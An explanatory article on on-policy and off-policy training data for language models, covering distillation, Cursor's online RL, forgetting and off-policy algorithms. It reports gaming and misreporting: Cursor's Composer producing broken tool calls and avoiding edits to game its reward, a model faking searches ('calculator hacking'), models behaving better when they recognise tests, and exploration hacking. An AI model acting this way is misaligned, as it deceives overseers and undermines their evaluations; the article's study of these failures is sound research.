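| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's score for the student's own tokens |

In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading steps most heavily. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

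A reward for the whole reply could not have located the error, and the more detailed signal also reduces the compute that training needs. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, who started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

Thinking Machines started its own replication from an 8B model that had trained on 400,000 examples written by another model and scored 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that further training on fixed examples would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing power to reach 70%, assuming an earlier trend continued.

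#### Training on a model's own fixed outputs

The coding agent that trained on its own samples under the same prompt learned nothing on average, but fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can still make it worse. Thinking Machines sampled replies from Qwen3-32B at temperature 1 and fine-tuned the same model on them. Its score on IF-eval, a test of instruction-following, fell at every practical learning rate.

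Thinking Machines suggests that random variation between batches is the cause. If an agent asks before deleting files with probability 0.9, it may ask in only eight of a batch of ten samples, and the push is then 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 instead of zero. The update changes the weights but not the dataset, so the data becomes slightly off-policy, and the gap can widen with later updates.

This can't fully explain the case of a single choice, because later batches would pull the agent back towards 0.9. The explanation is more plausible for long replies, where a small drift can take the model to states that the dataset doesn't cover. On-policy distillation avoids the problem by drawing new samples at every step and keeping the teacher fixed. Fine-tuning on company documents lowered Qwen3-8B's IF-eval score from 85% to 79%, and distillation from the original model then raised it to 83%.

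### When the teacher cannot help

DAgger needs an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes, and several papers from 2026 found that language-model teachers often can't. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut off a student's replies at different points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points above. All these replies were longer than 16,000 tokens, so many may already have gone wrong.

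*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model that fell into a loop of repeated text. Its teacher gave the repeated tokens high probabilities because repetition is easy to predict, so the student received little or no penalty.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, identified one cause of such loops. The student in their example tended to end its replies where the teacher would have continued, and at one position the teacher gave the end marker a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. Training strongly penalized the marker. But the student almost never sampled the tokens that the teacher preferred, so training barely reinforced them. The student's replies grew longer and more repetitive, while its agreement with the teacher stayed high.

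A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5B student with two teachers of similar ability. The slightly stronger teacher, a 7B model, produced no improvement. The other teacher was the student itself after reinforcement learning, and training with it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) also reports lasting progress with teachers of this kind.

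The most consistent remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's replies first, so that it gives the teacher's preferred tokens a reasonable probability. Fu and colleagues instead compared the two models on several likely tokens at each position, which raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 41.7%. However, ignoring special tokens that the two models write differently had already raised it to 40.7%, so most of the gain may have come from fixing a tokenization problem.

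### On-policy replies to unrepresentative prompts

For single replies, the policy gradient averages over prompts and the replies to them. Sampling replies from the current model makes the actions on-policy, but the prompts still come from the trainer's collection. If the coding agent trains only on bug fixes, every importance ratio can equal 1 even though no rollout involves scripts. Training may still change how the agent handles scripts, because the same weights produce that behaviour, but no reward depends on the result.

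Training on a narrow set of prompts is sometimes enough for a model to do well on other prompts. Thinking Machines distilled a mathematics model using a single calculus problem, with 256 replies at each of 20 steps, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. But the teacher was a further-trained version of the student, and both the training problem and the test were mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about uses unlike the training prompts.

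### Training on real use at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on requests from its own users. The results in this part are the company's own reports.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

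After each update, the existing data comes from an older policy, so Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and collects fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and benefited mainly from having fewer bad ones to reject.

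In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, but according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the computer is easy to simulate and the person directing the agent is not. Cursor instead collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on its benchmarks and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

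In a comparison on live traffic, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which real users did not prevent reward hacking, which is when a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted.

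- Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt costs nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

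In both cases the inputs were realistic and the actions close to on-policy, but the reward left out an outcome the agent could cause.

### Tests as another set of inputs

A safety test also has its own distribution of inputs, and a model may be able to tell test inputs from real ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of situations that look like tests and 2% of those that don't. If 99% of the test inputs look like tests, the measured rate is 0.12%. If only 5% of real inputs look like tests, the rate in use is 1.9%, about 16 times as high. The model's policy is the same in testing and in use, as it is for a model whose bad behaviour appears only under a certain system prompt.

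*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that a model can become more aware of being tested without anyone training it to. The study compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Between the two checkpoints, the share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In separate experiments with OpenAI's o3, such reasoning made covert rule-breaking less likely. A model's low rate of misbehaviour in a test may therefore be partly due to it recognising the test.

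#### Replaying real conversations

Developers can estimate how a new model will behave after release by testing it on inputs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones.

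The replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Much of the difference came from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but spontaneous remarks about being tested were also far more common in the alignment tests.

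Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, OpenAI also had tests that used prompts selected for difficulty. In those categories, replay was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates barely changed.

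Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Switching between old and new conversations changed the predictions by at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, such as differences in sampling software and tools. Realistic inputs are therefore not enough for accurate predictions if the policy under test differs from the deployed one.

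Agents are harder to replay, because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would give, when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls.

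Researchers outside AI companies rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions based on these chats were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the others, probably because few WildChat users asked a model to carry out long tasks with tools.

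Other organisations now use real traffic as a reference too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in deployment. The rates are similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

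Replay also can't replace tests for rare or new dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that developers probably do not yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that most need testing, so those tasks have no real traffic to replay. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

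## What counts as the model's own training data

Developers often describe training examples as "generated by this model". This identifies the weights, but whether the data is on-policy also depends on the rest of the policy that produced it and on the policy being trained. For example, replies the coding agent writes under its cautious system prompt are on-policy for training the agent with that prompt, but not for training it without the prompt.

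### Seven examples

In the table, the target policy is the coding agent with its current weights and its ordinary system prompt and harness, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. A hidden prompt is one that the training data omits.

| Example | What produced it | Can the trainer compute an importance ratio? | Can the data contain everything the target might do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollout in the deployment setting | The target policy | Yes, and it is 1 apart from numerical differences between engines | Yes |
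| Same weights at temperature 0.5 | The same network with a sharper sampler | Yes, from the probabilities after the temperature step | Yes, but rare actions become much rarer |
| Reply under a hidden prompt | The same weights with a different context | Only if someone saved the prompt | In principle, but the prompt may make some actions almost impossible |
| Last week's checkpoint | Older weights | Yes, if the engine recorded its probabilities or the developer kept the weights | In principle, but it rarely shows what the model has learned since |
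| Best of eight samples | The model and the scorer together | Only with an estimate of how each reply ranks | In practice no, because low-scoring replies almost never win |
| Reply edited by a user | The model and a person together | Not for the person's changes | No, only what the person kept or wrote |
| Another model's reply | A different network | Only if its operator supplies usable token probabilities | Often not in practice, because the two models have different habits |

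Every row except the first is off-policy for this target. The last row is also off-model, meaning a different model generated the data. The narrower term is useful because off-policy text that a model wrote itself can preserve abilities that another model's text damages, as de la Fuente and Conmy found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026).

Even when a trainer can compute the ratio, it may not help. Suppose the target takes some action with probability 0.5, but a hidden prompt lowers this to 0.0001. A set of 1,000 replies sampled with that prompt has only about a 10% chance of containing the action. If the action appears, each example of it gets a weight of 5,000.

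For the best of eight replies, the earlier formula gives a ratio of 1/(8C⁷), where C is the probability that a fresh reply scores lower. The ratio is 1/8 for the best possible reply, 16 for a reply of median quality and 1.25 million for one at the tenth percentile. The developer can avoid this problem by saving all eight replies, since together they are ordinary samples from the model.

Edited replies are harder to classify. Suppose the model writes three sentences and the user rewrites the second. The model wrote the first sentence in its real context. The user wrote the new second sentence, and the probability of that wording is unknown. The model wrote the third after its own version of the second, so the third sentence's recorded probabilities don't apply to the edited text. Users also tend to edit replies they dislike, so even the first sentences of edited replies are not a representative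 sample of the model's writing.

### What a training record needs

A trainer can tell these cases apart only if the record holds enough information.

| Item | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Token ids | Encoding the text again can give different tokens |
| Log-probability of each sampled token, after temperature and truncation | The importance ratio needs the probability that the sampler used |
| Sampler settings and the tokens allowed at each step | The learner has to apply the same temperature and truncation |
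| Weight version for each span of tokens | New weights can arrive in the middle of a rollout |
| Full context of every call, including the system prompt and tool definitions | The same reply has a different probability in another context |
| Harness version | The harness determines which texts run as actions and what those actions do |
| Marks for the tokens that the model wrote | Tool results and users' edits are not the model's actions |
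| Selection rules, with the rejected attempts if possible | Selection changes the distribution of the examples |
| Source of each prompt | The prompts determine which situations the data covers |

Most of this takes little space. A token id and a log-probability need about four bytes each, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens needs 80 kilobytes for both. With top-k sampling at k = 20, the lists of allowed tokens add 800 kilobytes.

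A developer can fill in some missing records later. With the old weights and the exact context, the training engine can recompute log-probabilities that are usually close to the original ones. But no calculation can recover a deleted system prompt or the number of rejected attempts. A file of 200 successful rollouts looks the same whether the agent made 200 attempts or 1,000, though the agent's success rate would be 100% in the first case and 20% in the second.

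The source of the prompts can matter even if the model's own reasoning stays in the data. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene. The trainer kept the model's reasoning in each example and applied the loss only to the final decision. Performance fell when interventions were more common in the training data than in deployment, and remained stable when the proportions matched.

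### Fine-tuning on another model's replies

Some departures from on-policy data do much more damage than others. In experiments from May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several student models on other models' replies to everyday instructions, then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores on instruction-following and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which usually need long reasoning. The size of the loss depended heavily on the combination of student and the model that wrote the replies.

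The researchers considered several explanations.

- **Weak teachers:** A student might imitate a less capable teacher's mistakes. But Qwen students also lost ability when they trained on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger models.
- **Improbable text:** Text that the student finds improbable might force large, erratic changes in the weights. But improbability predicted the damage only weakly, and lists of numbers from the teacher did less harm than its chat replies even though the student found them less probable.
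- **General damage to the weights:** The researchers trained students on a mixture of their own replies, labelled mode A, and the teacher's, labelled mode B. The students then lost ability only when the system prompt specified mode B, so the weights could still produce the original performance.
- **An unfamiliar reasoning style:** The student may copy the teacher's way of setting out an argument, which it has never learned to reason in. The researchers favour this explanation.

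The best evidence for the last explanation is that the students recovered easily. A little further training on chat replies that the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its mathematical performance, though these replies were unrelated to the test problems. Starting the student's answer with some of its old text also helped. When a student had 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, its disadvantage narrowed but didn't disappear.

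Most of these experiments trained a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights, a Qwen student still recovered fully with its own data, but a Llama model with 70 billion weights recovered only partly.

The researchers also had models write replies under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then fine-tuned each model on its own replies under a normal prompt. This data is off-policy but not off-model. Training on it caused little or no drop in performance, except on the instruction-following test, which directly penalises some features of pirate speech.

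#### The same content in the student's words

In the May experiments, the teachers' replies differed from the students' in both content and style. De la Fuente and Conmy controlled for content. They had GPT-4.1 write replies that showed concern for animal welfare or a wish for self-preservation. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote these replies to make the reasons more explicit, and the student trained on one of the two versions.

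The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when it did the rewriting itself than when GPT-4.1 did. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, while rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own. Text close to the student's usual writing therefore seems less likely to lower accuracy, even if another model wrote it. But GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly, so a trainer may have to accept some loss of ability to get a stronger effect.

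Human demonstrations raise a similar problem. People often write shorter solutions than a reasoning model does, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that a model may imitate or memorise these solutions without getting better at finding its own. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers without reasoning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. The paper instead uses a copy of the model as the teacher and shows it the demonstration, so the teacher's outputs include the new information but keep the model's usual style of reasoning.

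Training on short answers did less harm in the May experiments. Qwen3 models have separate modes with and without reasoning, and training them on another model's replies in the non-reasoning mode did less damage to the reasoning mode. The mode setting may have limited how much the training affected the other mode, just as irrelevant system prompts can limit the spread of training effects.

### Forgetting and distance from the original policy

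Training on a new task often weakens abilities a model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of fixed example answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

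As the model improved at the new task with GRPO, its scores on six other benchmarks, which measured its earlier abilities, stayed nearly unchanged. Those scores fell with fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A similar comparison with a robot policy showed the same pattern.

#### A smaller test

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained it to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone to classify each digit as even or odd. Any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different policies could reach perfect accuracy.

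The KL divergence between the original and new policies, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The same curve fitted both training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, consistent with the earlier point that distance between weights is a poor guide to change in behaviour. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

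Two further tests suggest that the resulting policy matters more than the algorithm. Fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Neither dataset came from the policy being trained, so off-policy data can preserve abilities if it leads to a policy close to the original.

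#### Why own samples lead to a nearby policy

Suppose a trainer samples from a policy p and keeps only correct replies. If Z is the probability of a correct reply, the kept replies have the distribution q₀(y) = p(y)/Z. For any other distribution q that contains only correct replies,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q₀) + log(1/Z).

The second term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q = q₀. The kept replies therefore follow the always-correct distribution closest to the original policy.

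For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.16 and 0.04. Keeping only the correct samples changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and the KL divergence of this new distribution from the model's original one is log 5, or about 1.61. A teacher that always gives the second answer is also always correct, but its KL divergence from the model's original distribution is log 25, or about 3.22.

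Shenfeld and colleagues extend this argument to policy-gradient training under simplifying assumptions. Their proof concerns the divergence from the new policy to the old one, but the divergence in the opposite direction predicted forgetting best. The two measures performed similarly in the small test, at 93% and 96%. It is still unclear why a larger change on the new task disrupts older abilities.

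Another experiment tested whether GRPO forgets less because it learns from wrong replies. On the chemistry task, on-policy training with only correct replies behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used both correct and incorrect replies behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. Whether the data comes from the model being trained therefore seems to matter more than whether it includes wrong replies.

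#### How fresh the data has to be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. The target tasks were instruction-following, general knowledge and the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Supervised fine-tuning used correct replies from Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the target task and the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

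| Student and target task | Gain, fine-tuning | Loss, fine-tuning | Gain, GRPO | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

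Fine-tuning on the student's own correct replies, collected once before training, still caused much more forgetting than GRPO at similar target accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested collecting new replies at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training prompts), using two Qwen models on the instruction and knowledge tasks. Forgetting was mild or absent, and target accuracy was at least as high as with the larger model's replies. In these tests, the data didn't have to be fresh at every step.

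Training on a model's own fixed data looks more harmful in these results than in the May experiments, where training on a model's own chat replies caused little loss. The training differed between the two in several ways, including the prompts and the selection of correct answers. The learning rate also matters. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, reporting in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the losses from specialised fine-tuning.

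Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting, so the rule in *RL's Razor* may not be general. Both groups still identify on-policy data as the main reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that models trained only on mathematics improved in other subjects mainly when the training was on-policy, whether it used rewards or supervised learning.

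### Algorithms designed for off-policy data

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning needs on-policy data less than the usual derivation suggests. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the simple update underlying GRPO without assuming that the replies come from the current policy. This update multiplies each reply's gradient by the reply's reward minus the group's average.

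1. The trainer looks for a policy π that earns more reward but stays near the current policy π_old. The best compromise has probabilities proportional to π_old(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), where r is the reward and τ sets the penalty for moving.
2. For that best policy, the quantity r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_old(y)) is the same for every reply. A trainer can therefore take any group of replies and penalise the squared differences between their values.
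3. At the start π equals π_old, so the logarithm is zero. One gradient step on this penalty is then proportional to the sum of (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ) over the replies, where r̄ is the group's average reward. This is the usual update.

The derivation shows that the update can be justified for off-policy replies, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In the paper's example, three actions earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and make up 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 of the data. The average reward is 0.58, so the pushes on the logits are 0.3 × (0 − 0.58) = −0.174, 0.6 × 0.22 = +0.132 and 0.1 × 0.42 = +0.042. With repeated updates, the policy converges on the second action because the best one is too rare in the data. For a learner that starts with equal probabilities, exact importance ratios would give pushes of −0.20, +0.07 and +0.13, which raise the third action's logit the most.

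The paper therefore recommends limiting the size of updates and choosing the mix of data deliberately. When the model was trained on GSM8K with replies generated by older weights, removing the importance ratio from the gradient made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, but training collapsed when clipping was removed as well. A much wider clipping range sped up training except when all the data came from the initial model. Dropping some failed replies or giving more weight to successful ones also worked well.

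Despite these findings, the recorded probabilities are necessary, because clipping uses the ratio to decide which tokens to ignore. All the off-policy data came from older versions of the same model, so the experiments provide no evidence about replies from other models.

#### Training with a lag of 400 updates

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use an objective built for delayed data. Their algorithm, OAPL, minimises

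( β log(π(y)/μ(y)) − (r(y) − V) )², with V = β log( average of exp(r/β) ),

where μ is the sampler, β controls how far the learner should move, and the average is over a group of replies to the same prompt.

Suppose one reply in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β = 1. Then V is log((e + 3)/4), or 0.36. The loss is zero when each correct reply is exp(0.64) = 1.90 times as probable as it was under the sampler and each wrong one is exp(−0.36) = 0.70 times as probable. The chance of a correct reply rises from 25% to about 48%, then stays there until the sampler gets new weights. Ordinary policy-gradient updates on the same fixed data have no stopping point like this, so they need clipping or another limit.

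Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, sending new weights to the sampler every 50 steps. OAPL did better on three competition benchmarks than GRPO with importance ratios, even though GRPO's data was at most one step old. OAPL also kept the model's outputs more varied.

In the coding experiment, a 14B model trained with OAPL for about 400 updates on replies from its initial weights, then generated one new dataset and trained for four more epochs. On 279 programming problems, it matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training samples and DeepCoder about 650,000. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so the reduction in samples is better supported than any difference in ability.

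OAPL can learn from old data, but it still needs accurate records of the policy that produced it. It divides by the inference engine's own probabilities, and it empties the data buffer whenever the sampler gets new weights, so that every estimate of V comes from a single version of the sampler. In the coding experiment, the trainer also removed every problem that the initial model never solved, since V gives no useful signal when all the rewards are zero.

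### When to match the deployed policy and when to depart from it

Close matching is most valuable when the trainer uses rewards to improve a particular agent, because a mismatch can lead the trainer to reward actions that would fail in use. It is also safer when the agent already succeeds sometimes and the developer wants to preserve its other abilities. Data from older weights is often acceptable if the records are complete and the algorithm limits how much the learner changes.

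On-policy training cannot teach an agent something it never does. Suppose the coding agent should check for a backup before deleting files, but does so in only one rollout in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 1% chance of containing an example, so a reward for checking would almost never have an effect. A model might also deliberately avoid an action to prevent training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training on another model's replies is one possible response, and this partly motivated the May experiments.

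Before training an agent to imitate another model directly, a developer can often try data closer to the agent's own outputs. If the agent checks for backups when a prompt tells it to, context distillation can teach it to do so without the prompt. If no prompt works, the agent can rewrite an expert's solution in its own words, or a stronger model can score the agent's own tokens through on-policy distillation. Direct imitation is most useful when the agent can't produce a usable version. Recontextualization and inoculation also change the prompt, to control what a model learns from flawed rewards or examples.

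Mixing in the model's own replies can limit the damage from off-model data. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's replies to teach it principles intended to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, but this lowered its accuracy on GPQA. Adding Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions from the start of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept misbehaviour low. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not restore the accuracy.

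The order of training mattered too. When the trainer added Qwen's own answers only afterwards, the model's accuracy recovered but much of the new behaviour disappeared. In another test, later training on Qwen's own answers removed up to 88% of the improvement from fine-tuning alone, but at most 39% when the model had first trained on documents about the principles. Each figure comes from a single training run. So data that restores a model's old reasoning can also restore the behaviour the developer wanted to change.

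A developer may need off-policy examples only at the beginning of training. If training on demonstrations raises the rate of backup checks from one rollout in 100,000 to one in 50, a batch of 1,000 rollouts will contain about 20 with a check. The developer can then return to fresh rollouts in the deployment setting and reward the checks the agent makes itself.
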